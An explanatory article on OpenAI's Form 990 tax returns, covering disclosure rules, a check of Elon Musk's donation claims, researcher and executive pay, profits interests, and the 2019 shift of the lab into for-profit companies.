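# What Form 990 tax returns reveal about the governance of nonprofit AI labs

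## What Form 990 is and what it asks of a nonprofit AI lab

Form 990 is the annual information return that most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file with the Internal Revenue Service and show to anyone who asks. It covers the organization's mission, finances, directors and directors' pay, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. Universities and hospitals file it, as do a few organizations that build or study artificial intelligence. The best known of these is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and still has one at the head of its group of companies. Privately held companies do not have to disclose anything comparable to the public, so journalists, critics and scholars have looked to these returns for evidence of how nonprofit AI labs govern themselves.

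### A charity and the companies beneath it

The OpenAI nonprofit is a 501(c)(3), named after the section of the Internal Revenue Code that exempts charitable, educational, scientific and similar organizations from income tax. Donors can deduct their gifts to it. In exchange, the charity must operate exclusively for its exempt purposes, and none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. It has a board but no owners. Because it generally owes no income tax, its yearly return serves mainly to inform the IRS and the public.

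The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require an exempt organization to file the full form if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000, with exceptions for churches and some others. Smaller organizations can file a short version or an electronic notice. Private foundations, which are typically funded by one or a few donors, file Form 990-PF instead. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports gross receipts of $691,271 and assets of about $14.7 million, both above the thresholds for the full form.

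OpenAI's history explains why those figures are small for an organization with its reach. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm, moved most of the staff there, and capped the profits that investors and employees could take. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI restructured the for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and took the name OpenAI Foundation.

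Tax law does not prohibit a charity from controlling a business. Under the IRS instructions, a charity can legitimately transfer assets to a for-profit subsidiary at fair market value in exchange for an interest in it. The instructions also give examples of safeguards for ventures with taxable partners: enough control to keep the venture serving the charity's purpose, priority for that purpose over the other participants' profits, and contracts on terms that are arm's length or more favorable to the charity. The OpenAI nonprofit's description of its arrangements in 2024 closely follows this list.

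A charity's Form 990 does not cover its whole group. Each organization files under its own taxpayer number, and a charity may not file a consolidated return that includes a separate company's accounts, with two exceptions. The charity reports all the income and assets of a "disregarded entity", a company with a single owner that tax law treats as part of that owner. For a partnership, it reports only its own share. If a subsidiary is taxed as a corporation, the charity reports only what it receives from the subsidiary, such as a dividend.

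For 2024 the OpenAI nonprofit listed one disregarded entity, three partnerships and nine corporations, and stated that it "was not allocated any income or loss" that year. Its reported revenue therefore doesn't include ChatGPT subscriptions. The companies have their own tax filings, but outsiders have no right to see them. The IRS's *Publicity and Disclosure of Form 990* explains that tax returns are confidential unless a specific provision allows their disclosure, and that section 6104, which makes Form 990 public, applies to exempt organizations.

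### The core form, part by part

Every filer completes all twelve parts of the core form. Some are administrative. Part II holds the signature, Part IV is a checklist that determines which schedules the filer must add, Part V covers other tax filings, and Part XI reconciles opening and closing net assets. The following parts matter for governance.

**Part I** is a one-page summary of the organization, its board and its finances. The filer can describe either its mission or its main activities on the first line. The lines below give headcounts and two years of financial totals side by side. The 2024 return lists nine voting directors, eight of them independent under the form's definition, and one employee.

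In **Part III**, the filer states its mission and describes what it did during the year. The mission given here must be one the board has adopted, and a filer without one must write "None". The filer then describes its three largest programs by expense, using specific measurements where it can. For 2024, OpenAI reported $7.7 million of program spending, nearly all of it grants. It also credited the nonprofit, "through its control" of the for-profit companies, with early research on the video model Sora and the free release of the o1-mini reasoning model, though the return does not include the cost of building those models.

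**Part VI** covers the board, the organization's policies and the documents it makes public. The filer reports the number of board members on the last day of the tax year. Other lines cover family and business ties among directors and officers, who can appoint directors, whether the board keeps minutes, and whether the organization has made significant changes to its articles or bylaws. These lines often require little detail. If two directors do business together, the filer must name them but can describe their connection simply as a "business relationship". If the bylaws have changed, the filer must describe the change but doesn't have to attach the new text unless the organization's name changed.

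**Part VII** lists the people who run the organization and what they earn. It covers every director and officer who served at any point in the year, paid or not, so it includes people left out of the year-end count in Part VI. The filer must also list up to twenty "key employees" with more than $150,000 in reportable compensation and real authority over the organization or a tenth of it, then up to five other employees with more than $100,000. Separate rules cover people who have left their posts. The columns show pay from the charity, pay from related organizations, and an estimate of benefits and other compensation. The second column discloses some pay from for-profit companies, but only for people who belong on the charity's list for another reason. A star researcher employed only by a subsidiary will generally not appear. Reportable compensation is the amount on US wage and contractor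 tax forms, so it excludes equity that has not yet been taxed.

**Part VIII** lists revenue by source. In 2024, investment income made up $686,838 of the OpenAI nonprofit's $691,271 in revenue. **Part IX** lists expenses by type and purpose, and **Part X** lists assets and liabilities at the start and end of the year. **Part XII** records whether an outside accountant has compiled, reviewed or audited the financial statements. The OpenAI nonprofit answered that an accountant had compiled or reviewed its statements but that nobody had audited them.

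### The schedules

Lettered schedules supply the detail behind the core form. Seven of them bear on a lab's governance.

| Schedule | What the filer reports | In the 2024 return of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Why it counts as a public charity, with five years of financial support | Public support of 86.75%, against a threshold of one third |
| B | Large contributors and what they gave | Answered that it did not have to complete one |
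| I | Grants to organizations and individuals in the United States | 22 grants, $7,610,333 in total |
| J | A breakdown of pay for former officers and directors on the list and for the better-paid current ones | Three people |
| L | Loans, grants and business deals with insiders | Answered "No" to every question that would trigger it |
| O | Explanations in the filer's own words | Eleven short entries |
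| R | Related organizations and dealings with them | Thirteen companies |

Schedule A affects how much outsiders can learn about a charity's funding. A charity that fails the schedule's public support tests becomes a private foundation, and private foundations must disclose their donors' names. Schedule O is the only one of the seven schedules that everyone must file. Its contents are also the least predictable, because the form requires explanations for certain answers but filers largely decide how long and candid those explanations are.

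### What the law requires and what the form merely asks

A charity's answers in Part VI mostly describe how it is governed, rather than whether it has followed the law. Section B covers conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, document retention and the setting of executive pay, and its heading describes these as "policies not required by the Internal Revenue Code". According to the IRS instructions for Part VI as a whole, federal tax law generally does not mandate particular management structures or practices. A charity can therefore report that it has no conflict-of-interest policy and no independent directors and still file a proper return.

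Every filer must complete Part VI, and an incomplete or incorrect return can bring a penalty. A lab breaks no tax rule by not having a whistleblower policy, but anyone who willfully files a fraudulent return, for example by knowingly making a false claim that the lab has such a policy, risks a fine or prison.

The IRS asks about these policies because it believes they improve compliance with the rules that are legally binding. The most important of those rules bans private benefit from a charity's earnings. An insider who receives more from a charity than they gave in return owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they do not correct it in time. A director or officer who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction.

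On line 15, a nonprofit reports whether people without a conflict of interest approved the chief executive's pay, using data on comparable jobs and keeping a record made at the time. The law doesn't require these steps, but a board that takes them gains a legal presumption that the pay is reasonable, which the IRS can overturn only with contrary evidence. The tax code also doesn't require a written policy on whistleblowers or records, but federal criminal law forbids retaliating against people who report federal offenses and destroying documents to obstruct a federal investigation.

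A "Yes" in Section B therefore means that the board or one of its committees had adopted the policy by the end of the year and that the policy covered the whole organization. It does not show whether the policy is any good. In an example from the IRS, a preparer emails the finished return to every director before filing, and none of them reads it. The charity may still answer "Yes" to the question of whether it gave the board a copy, provided that it states on Schedule O that there was no review.

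Outsiders also have no right to see the policies themselves. On line 19, the charity reports whether it made its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements public. Federal tax law requires it to do so only for documents that were part of a public filing, such as the application for exemption, so it can lawfully answer "No documents available to the public."

### Signature, deadlines and public inspection

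The president, treasurer or another authorized officer must sign the return, declaring under penalties of perjury that it is "true, correct, and complete" to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief. Because of that qualification, a signer who lies faces much greater legal risk than one who is careless or badly informed. Some entries also depend on what other people tell the charity, which only has to make a reasonable effort, such as sending an annual questionnaire, to find out about its directors' outside ties.

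A charity that reports by calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year. It can get an automatic six-month extension, to 15 November, by filing a short form. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return on Monday, 17 November 2025, which was the extended deadline because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

Filing later than that carries a small penalty. For 2025 returns it is $25 a day, up to $13,000 or 5 percent of gross receipts, whichever is less. Organizations with gross receipts above $1,309,500 pay $130 a day, up to $65,000. The penalty depends on the nonprofit's own receipts, so at those rates one with the OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 income would owe at most $13,000, however large the companies under it. The more serious penalty is automatic loss of tax exemption, which applies to an organization that files nothing for three years in a row.

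According to the IRS's *Exempt organization public disclosure and availability requirements*, a charity must let the public see its annual returns and its application for exemption. The IRS also supplies copies. Anyone can inspect the documents at the charity's main office during business hours. People who ask for copies there should normally get them the same day, and those who ask in writing should get them within 30 days, for no more than the cost of copying and postage. A charity that posts the documents online can direct people there instead of making copies. It must keep each return available for three years.

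Donors' names are the main exception to public disclosure. Charities must still give them to the IRS on Schedule B, as the IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns* notes, but a public charity can remove names and addresses from the copy it shows to others. The amounts stay in unless they would clearly identify the donor. The IRS's guidance on exemption applications conflicts. The instructions for Form 990 say a public charity may withhold contributors' names there too, but the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* says names on an application are open to disclosure.

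In practice, few readers write to the charity for its returns. The IRS posts returns for download, as page images and as structured data, and updates its data sets monthly. ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer Update Full Text of Nearly Two Million Records* recounts that the IRS began releasing the structured data in 2016 because the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org had sued for it and won. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, runs a free database built on these files. Its OpenAI page, *Openai Inc*, has returns for every year from 2016 to 2024, though amended returns may be missing. The charity itself must keep returns open to the public for only three years. Readers can also try state charity regulators, since many states take a copy of the federal form. The OpenAI nonprofit's return lists two states that require one, California and Delaware.

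## Who paid for OpenAI? Checking Elon Musk's claim against tax filings

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and sat on the nonprofit's board until February 2018. In March 2023 he complained on Twitter that a nonprofit "to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. A week later he wrote that he had given "the first $100 million". Mark Harris of the technology news site TechCrunch checked the claim against filings with the IRS and a state regulator, and published the results on 17 May. According to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, which summarizes the investigation, Harris could trace only about $15 million to Musk.

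The public copies of OpenAI's returns omit donors' names, so they don't show how much Musk gave. In the returns that ProPublica lists, Musk appears only as an unpaid director, for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Harris therefore relied on indirect evidence. The nonprofit's total receipts limited what any one person could have given, and other organizations' returns showed some of what they had given to it.

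### The most Musk could have given

Harris calculated that the nonprofit received no more than $133.2 million through 2021. Anyone can repeat the calculation by adding up the contributions reported on each year's return.

| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
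| 2020 and 2021 | $2,664,527 | $133,175,516 |

Musk cannot have given more than this total minus what everyone else gave. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization and another well-known large donor, awarded OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, according to the wiki Timelines. If it had paid the whole grant by 2021, Musk could have given at most $103.2 million. A gift of $100 million was still arithmetically possible, but only if all the remaining donors together gave about $3 million in six years. Each additional donor that a reporter can identify lowers the maximum Musk could have given.

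Musk's claim to have given "the first $100 million" is easier to disprove. By the end of 2018, ten months after he left the board, the nonprofit had received $96.9 million from all its donors combined. For the claim to be true, Musk would have to have been the only donor until some time in 2019.

At its launch, OpenAI announced a funding commitment of $1 billion. Musk had called for "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" in an email that OpenAI later published. By the same totals, the nonprofit received about 13 percent of the $1 billion through 2021.

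Contributions are an imperfect measure of who supported the lab. The return data on Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* show that the 2018 figure includes $20 million that an unnamed donor pledged in 2017 and that the nonprofit's financial statements counted that year. It also includes a gift of listed securities worth $5,005,426, also from an unnamed donor. At the end of 2017, the nonprofit owed $3,006,575 to insiders such as officers or directors. That loan was not a contribution, and it was no longer on the balance sheet a year later. Form 990 also excludes the donated use of facilities from contributions, so the $133.2 million would not include the value of any office space a backer let the lab use for free.

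### Ten million dollars by way of YC.org

Harris also checked the tax filings of the organizations that gave the money. A private foundation must list its grants on its public return, and a public charity lists its larger grants to US organizations on Schedule I. These filings can therefore reveal the source of a gift even when OpenAI's return hides it.

In 2016 the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to YC.org, a nonprofit associated with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. YC.org gave $10 million to OpenAI. If the money arrived that same year, it made up nearly three quarters of the nonprofit's contributions for 2016. OpenAI's public return doesn't show the gift, so Harris could connect Musk to the lab only by comparing the two grants. As of May 2023, the $10 million was the only cash contribution from Musk to OpenAI on the public record.

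YC gave OpenAI another $16 million in 2017, and Harris judged that at least $5 million of it was likely Musk's. That amount and the first gift add up to the $15 million. TechCrunch said the whole sum could be traced "definitively" to Musk. This seems too strong, because a third of it depends on an inference about whose money YC was passing on.

The $15 million is also a minimum, because the method finds only gifts that went through an organization with a public return. If Musk paid OpenAI from his own bank account, the payments would appear in his personal tax records and the IRS's copy of Schedule B, neither of which is public.

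### What Musk said under oath

The day before Harris published, Musk had already lowered his claim from $100 million, telling CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number but that it was "on the order of $50 million". In 2024, after Musk sued, OpenAI stated that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Those figures add up to roughly $135 million, close to the total in the returns.

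The lawsuit went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and he sought as much as $134 billion in damages. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, repeatedly asked him how much he had given. After the judge told Musk to answer, he replied, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) adds that he had made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an office building for the lab. He stopped the rent donations in 2020, two years after leaving the board, according to Courthouse News.

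Musk argued that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, but he stuck to the dollar figure, telling the jury that he gave the founders "$38 million of essentially free funding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Local News Matters reported that Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced the donations for the court and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The $38 million figure comes from Musk himself, but he gave it under oath and had no obvious reason to understate it.

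The $38 million figure shows that Harris was right to reject Musk's claim of $100 million. If it includes the money that went through YC.org, the filings had revealed about 39 percent of Musk's giving, and about $23 million could not be traced to him through public records. Harris accurately described the $15 million as the amount that could be traced, but a reader who took it for Musk's total would have been further off than one who believed his revised claim of $50 million.

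A better estimate was available in Schedule A of the 2020 return, which OpenAI signed in November 2021. The schedule's public support test counts each donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over five years. The charity enters the excess on line 5 and subtracts it from its public support. OpenAI's total support for 2016 to 2020 was $133,339,759, so the cap was $2,666,795 per donor. OpenAI entered $41,040,826 on line 5.

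Suppose that one person was responsible for the entire excess. That person's gifts would then equal the excess plus one cap:

$41,040,826 + $2,666,795 = $43,707,621

No single donor subject to the cap can have given more than this in those five years. If Musk gave directly, this limit rules out both $100 million and $50 million, and is not far above the $38 million he later swore to. But the cap exempts gifts that reached OpenAI through a public charity, and Musk's best-documented gift went through another nonprofit. This is a serious gap, so Schedule A supports the lower figures but doesn't prove them.

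### Why outsiders still cannot identify the donors

The public copies of OpenAI's returns contain almost nothing from Schedule B, the list of large contributors. In the 2020 return, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces both the donor's name and the amount. In the 2023 return, OpenAI answered that it had to complete the schedule, which means at least one donor gave $5,000 or more. Contributions that year were $5,023,159, up from $1,611 the year before, but the public copy does not show whether that was one gift or many.

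Schedule A of the 2024 return seems to offer a way to check, because a large gift from a single donor should result in an amount on line 5. For 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported $7,693,730 in contributions and $1,175,096 in interest and similar income, for total support of $8,868,826. It entered zero on line 5, so all the contributions counted as public support, giving a reported share of 86.75 percent, well above the required third.

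That result depends heavily on who gave the $5,023,159. The table compares the reported figures with what they would be if one ordinary donor (a person, company or private foundation subject to the 2 percent cap) had given the whole amount.

| | As reported | If one ordinary donor gave the 2023 money |
|---|---|---|
| Total support, 2020–2024 | $8,868,826 | $8,868,826 |
| Cap per donor (2 percent) | $177,377 | $177,377 |
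| Excluded on line 5 | $0 | $4,845,782 |
| Public support | $7,693,730 | $2,847,948 |
| Public support share | 86.75% | 32.1% |

In the hypothetical, OpenAI falls just short of one third, but this is not evidence that it made a mistake. The cap does not apply to gifts from other public charities or government bodies. If the money came from a community foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants), OpenAI was right to count every dollar. The money could also have come from 29 or more ordinary donors, each staying under the cap. The calculation shows only that checking the 86.75 percent requires the donors' names, which the IRS has and outsiders do not.

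An excluded "unusual grant" isn't the explanation either. The form allows a charity to leave such a grant out of the calculation, but OpenAI's contributions on Schedule A match those elsewhere in its returns, so it didn't use that option.

The 2024 return gives OpenAI's public support share for 2023 as 98.78 percent. The yearly figures in the returns add up to $41,269,297 in contributions and $41,777,243 in total support for 2019 to 2023. Dividing the first by the second also gives 98.78 percent, so OpenAI must again have excluded essentially nothing for large donors. If it applied the rule correctly, the $33.58 million it received in 2019 came from donors exempt from the cap, or from ordinary donors who each gave no more than about $835,500 over the five years. That is compatible with the $41 million excess in the 2020 return if the biggest ordinary donors gave their money before 2019, but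 the public copies don't show whether they did.

Falling below one third in 2024 would not by itself have turned OpenAI into a private foundation. The form lets a charity qualify on the previous year's percentage, and one with a share of at least 10 percent can try to qualify on its particular facts and circumstances. After the restructuring of October 2025, some commentators speculated that the renamed OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill explains why the foundation still qualifies as a public charity in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper for a UCLA law school center on nonprofits.

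## What researchers and executives were paid

Part VII of each OpenAI return lists the charity's directors, officers and best-paid employees, along with their pay. The charity employed the lab's staff until 2019, so its returns up to then show what a leading AI lab paid some of its researchers, information that is rarely public.

### Salaries and signing bonuses, 2016 and 2017

OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to return data on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. Sixteen of them received more than $100,000 from the charity, and the return lists seven of these by name. Schedule J divides their pay into base and bonus.

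| 2016 | Base pay | Bonus | Reportable pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, research director | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow, research scientist | $208,243 | $600,000 | $808,243 |
| Pieter Abbeel, technical staff | $175,000 | $250,000 | $425,000 |
| Vicki Cheung, research engineer | $297,917 | none | $297,917 |
| John Schulman, senior researcher | $275,000 | none | $275,000 |
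| Greg Brockman, chief technology officer | $175,000 | none | $175,000 |
| Diederik Kingma, technical staff | $172,917 | none | $172,917 |

Sutskever's pay alone made up about 17 percent of everything the charity spent that year.

Few people noticed these figures until April 2018, when the New York Times reported the pay of Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel. The Independent republished the article, and Inverse and other outlets repeated the numbers. The Times treated the return as evidence of how much AI experts could earn across the industry. It noted that OpenAI had recruited Sutskever and Goodfellow from Google, and that all three totals included signing bonuses.

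The bonuses make the totals a poor guide to ordinary salaries. Goodfellow started in March and Abbeel in June, so their annualized base pay was roughly $250,000 and $300,000, close to what Cheung and Schulman earned without a bonus. Sutskever's base of $900,000 was far higher than anyone else's on the list.

The Times also warned that OpenAI's figures might understate market pay, because a nonprofit cannot offer stock options. They might also overstate it, because a lab without options may have to pay more in cash to compete. The return doesn't show which is true, because it covers only OpenAI's pay.

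For 2017, ProPublica lists pay of $748,908 for Sutskever, $718,728 for Schulman, $658,077 for Abbeel, $545,833 for Kingma, $508,584 for Wojciech Zaremba and $424,231 for Andrej Karpathy. Sutskever's pay had fallen by 61 percent from 2016, while Schulman's had more than doubled. Goodfellow, the second-highest-paid person in 2016, was no longer on the list. The pay structure had therefore already changed when the Times article appeared in April 2018.

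In 2018, the last full year before the staff moved, Brockman and Sutskever each received $175,000, far less than the researchers listed alongside them. Schulman received $541,667, Jakub Pachocki $416,667, Szymon Sidor $413,334, Kingma $385,128 and Dario Amodei $384,167. OpenAI did not explain the difference, and the form does not require an explanation.

In its 2018 return, according to the data on Civic Intelligence, OpenAI reported that nine people received more than $100,000 from the charity, the same number it listed by name. That count is hard to believe, because OpenAI also reported $12.2 million in wages for staff other than officers and key employees, and the five named researchers account for only $2.1 million of that. If everyone else was below the threshold, the remaining $10.1 million would have been spread across at least 101 more employees. Nearly a third of the staff had been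 above the threshold two years earlier, so the preparer probably counted only the people listed by name. The named salaries don't depend on this count, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many highly paid people worked at the lab.

### Fewer names each year

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Staff moved to it from the charity during the year, so the 2019 return lists pay from both. Brockman and Sutskever each received $29,167 from the charity, which is two months' pay at $175,000 a year. The rest of their 2019 pay came from the company. The researcher Christopher Olah received $286,073 from the charity and $133,485 from the company. Scott Gray, another member of the technical staff, received $74,167 from the charity and $343,599 from the company.

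The list shrank after that because a charity has to name only its own best-paid employees, not the company's. The table shows how many staff on each list were not directors, officers or key employees, and who among them was paid the most.

| Year | Other staff named | Best-paid of them | Reportable pay from charity and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5 | Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 |
| 2017 | 5 | John Schulman | $718,728 |
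| 2018 | 5 | John Schulman | $541,667 |
| 2019 | 5 | David Luan | $492,765 |
| 2020 | 5 | Jerry Tworek | $292,954 |
| 2021 | 2 | Reiichiro Nakano | $214,647 |
| 2022 | 1 | Rosemary Campbell | $180,000 |
| 2023 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | 0 | | |

The later returns still correctly named the charity's best-paid employees, but hardly any of the laboratory's researchers were among them. The falling figures in the last column therefore do not mean that OpenAI cut researchers' pay. Schulman, for example, stayed at OpenAI until 2024 but dropped off the list after 2019, when his combined pay was $466,932. Three of the five staff named in OpenAI's 2020 return worked only for the charity, and the other two split their weeks equally between it and the company. OpenAI reported two employees at the charity by 2022 and only one by 2024.

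The expense lines also became less informative. For 2019, OpenAI reported other salaries and wages of minus $1,264,221. Payroll can't be negative, so the charity must have subtracted something, most likely money that the company paid back. The 2023 return is a clearer example. Part VII lists $53,720 in pay from the charity: $50,000 for Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, and $3,720 for Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive that November. Yet Part IX lists no spending on pay. In Schedule O, OpenAI explains that a related organization "paid or reimbursed" the officers' compensation. Part VII therefore shows what people received, and Part IX only the portion that the charity bore.

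### Altman, Brockman and Sutskever

The returns must list directors and officers whatever they earn, so the record for OpenAI's leaders is longer. In the table, the first figure in each cell is reportable pay from the charity and related organizations combined. The second is estimated other compensation, such as benefits.

| Year | Sam Altman | Greg Brockman | Ilya Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0 / $0 | $175,000 / $5,801 | $1,900,000 / $12,282 |
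| 2017 | $0 / $0 | $264,201 / $6,801 | $748,908 / $14,521 |
| 2018 | $0 / $0 | $175,000 / $7,570 | $175,000 / $15,938 |
| 2019 | $24,143 / $3,957 | $41,692 / $30,522 | $263,441 / $24,495 |
| 2020 | $55,108 / $8,472 | $55,108 / $95,865 | $298,372 / $40,467 |
| 2021 | $58,333 / $8,459 | $57,442 / $16,338 | $278,609 / $16,338 |
| 2022 | $62,400 / $11,146 | $95,659 / $18,068 | $312,849 / $21,723 |
| 2023 | $64,957 / $11,044 | $65,000 / $20,184 | $300,000 / $22,201 |
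| 2024 | $65,638 / $48,036 | $240,176 / $24,013 | $108,149 / $11,389 |

Altman took no pay in the first three years. Schedule L of the 2016 return names him as the lender of $3,750,000 for the charity's operations. The same return reports $34,637 in interest expense and a noncash contribution of $3,784,637, valued by "loan balance". The loan and the interest add up exactly to the contribution, so Altman appears to have forgiven the debt, though the copy of the return hides donors' names on Schedule B. The year's other contributions total exactly $10 million, the size of YC.org's grant.

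From 2020 Altman's salary stayed close to the legal minimum for his kind of job. California requires employers to pay most salaried professionals and managers at least twice the minimum wage, if they want to treat them as exempt from overtime. In 2022 the minimum wage for larger employers was $15 an hour, which gives:

$15 × 2 × 2,080 hours = $62,400

Altman's reportable pay for 2022 was exactly that amount, and his pay in the other years was within about $1,100 of the corresponding minimum. Brockman's pay in 2020, 2021 and 2023 was similar. OpenAI does not say that it set their salaries this way, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

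The column for other compensation is harder to interpret. Altman's other compensation rose from $11,044 in 2023 to $48,036 in 2024. Schedule J breaks compensation down by type, but it includes a current officer only if reportable and other compensation together exceed $150,000, and Altman's total was $113,674. Brockman's total exceeded the threshold by $973 in 2020. Schedule J for that year lists all $95,865 of his other compensation as nontaxable benefits but does not identify them.

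Brockman and Sutskever left the board in November 2023, and the 2024 return lists them as former directors. A charity has to name former officers and key employees only if they received more than $100,000. OpenAI could have left out Brockman, its president, if he had earned the same in 2024 as in 2023. Sutskever's $108,149 was just over the threshold and is consistent with a $300,000 salary that ended when he left OpenAI in May.

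If the reported hours are right, the companies were paying for work that two officers did for the charity. For 2024, OpenAI estimated that Altman worked five hours a week for the charity and 35 for related organizations, yet the charity paid him nothing. Clark spent a quarter of his time on the charity but received 7 percent of his reportable pay from it. OpenAI called its method for dividing Clark's pay "a conservative estimate".

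### How a valuable stake can count as zero

These figures exclude the value of any stake in OpenAI's companies, because reportable pay leaves out equity that has not yet been taxed. The amounts come from box 5 of Form W-2, for wages, and specified boxes of two versions of Form 1099, for payments to contractors and others.

OpenAI's companies rewarded some people with profits interests. A profits interest gives its holder a share of a partnership's future profits and growth, but no share of its existing value. Suppose a partnership worth $1 billion grants an employee 1 percent of any value above that. If the partnership closed and paid out its assets the same day, the employee would get nothing. If it grew to $11 billion, the interest would be worth $100 million.

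Two IRS revenue procedures, from 1993 and 2001, set out when the agency will treat the grant of a profits interest as untaxed. Where they apply, the grant adds nothing to a wage form that year, and a later rise in the interest's value does not create wages either. Holders who sell usually report a capital gain on their own tax returns, so someone can become very rich from a profits interest without the gain appearing in the pay columns of Form 990.

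Filers must state on Schedule J whether anyone on the Part VII list participated in "an equity-based compensation arrangement" with the charity or a related organization. A filer that answers "Yes" must list the people and provide the applicable amounts. In its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "Yes" and wrote that three individuals held profits interests from a related organization. It added that vesting generally depended on continued service, and that the interests had "a liquidation value of $0 at grant". It did not name the three individuals or report the size of their stakes or their year-end value. The 2023 return has nearly identical wording.

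OpenAI can reasonably defend reporting zero if the interests had no liquidation value at grant and produced no taxable pay during the year. The missing names are harder to defend, because the form explicitly calls for a list of persons.

For 2020, OpenAI answered "No" to the same question, even though in 2019 it had created a company in which employees could earn a capped profit. Perhaps none of the fifteen people on the 2020 list participated in the arrangement that year, or the preparer read the question more narrowly than in later years. The return includes no explanation because only a "Yes" requires one.

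### Who held the interests

The three holders of profits interests were probably Brockman, Clark and Sutskever. The 2024 list has twelve people, made up of eight outside directors, these three and Altman. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company has described his only interest as a small, indirect one through a Y Combinator fund. If that is right, and if no outside director held a profits interest, only the other three remain. The 2023 list gives the same result if Shear, who served for ten days, is excluded.

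The size of the stakes is still an open question, but even a tiny stake could be worth more than many years of salary. At the $30 billion valuation that Musk cited in March 2023, 0.1% would be $30 million, or a hundred times Sutskever's reportable pay for the year. A profits interest would be worth less, because it covers only growth after the grant, but the comparison shows that salary is a poor measure of a founder's financial incentives.

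The lack of ownership details in the returns mattered at the 2026 trial, where Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves. The returns show total reportable pay for 2019 to 2024 of $330,579 for Altman and $555,077 for Brockman, too little to make either man rich. But the accusation was about what the business was worth to them, and the returns show only that some people held stakes, not who held them or how large they were.

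Altman's position is unusual because much of his wealth is in other companies, such as Reddit. Officers don't have to list their personal investments on Form 990. His low salary and lack of direct equity show that he had little to gain from OpenAI as an employee or shareholder, but not whether its decisions affected the value of his other investments.

### The case for counting only taxed pay

Form 990 bases its pay columns on wage forms for good reasons. The amounts already exist, the IRS can compare them with what the employer reported, and hospitals and AI labs count pay the same way. Equity in a private company is harder to report because it has no daily market price and an employee who leaves early may lose any unvested interest. Counting each year's growth in its value as pay could also give an employee a very large reported income in a year when they received no cash.

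But charities already report estimates on the form, where the last pay column is headed "estimated amount of other compensation". Companies that raise money from investors also get an imperfect price for their shares from time to time. A requirement to report each officer's percentage stake would avoid the valuation problem. Readers of OpenAI's returns would also have learned more about its leaders' incentives from those stakes than from nine years of salaries.

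The returns confirm that Altman drew a small salary, and that since 2019 it came from the companies rather than from charitable funds. Unless the signed returns are false, he received no large cash bonus in any of the nine years. OpenAI also answered "No" for 2020, 2023 and 2024 when asked whether it owed the federal tax on nonprofit pay above $1 million. Those answers are consistent with the pay in Part VII, but they don't show that the officers' stakes were worth less than $1 million.

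The October 2025 restructuring may make future entries more revealing. The main for-profit is now a corporation, so it can't issue profits interests, which only partnerships can do. Companies often pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. The value of the shares normally counts as wages when the employee receives them, so a large award to an officer would produce a large figure in Part VII.

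The returns reveal least about who approved the profits interests. For 2016, OpenAI reported that the board set pay using data on comparable jobs, including other organizations' Forms 990. In its 2020 return and another filed in 2022, it credited "a committee of disinterested Board members". For 2023, it answered "No" when asked whether independent people had reviewed the chief executive's pay. For 2024, it answered "Yes" and explained that a compensation committee had approved Altman's pay "in a prior year". The profits interests raise a more serious question than the $65,638 salary, which few people would dispute is reasonable for running OpenAI. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 return identifies who approved those interests.

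## How the laboratory left the return: related companies and revenue after 2019

OpenAI's 2018 return covered a whole AI laboratory, including its researchers and payroll. By the 2024 return, the filer was a charity with one employee and thirteen companies under it. The research, staff and sales had moved into those companies, which appear on the form mainly in Schedule R, where a filer lists its related organizations.

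### The handover of 2019

OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. The new company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners typically put in money and share the profits. OpenAI capped the returns to investors and employees, with a limit of 100 times the investment for first-round investors, and left everything above the caps to the nonprofit. It also put the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, ahead of investors' returns.

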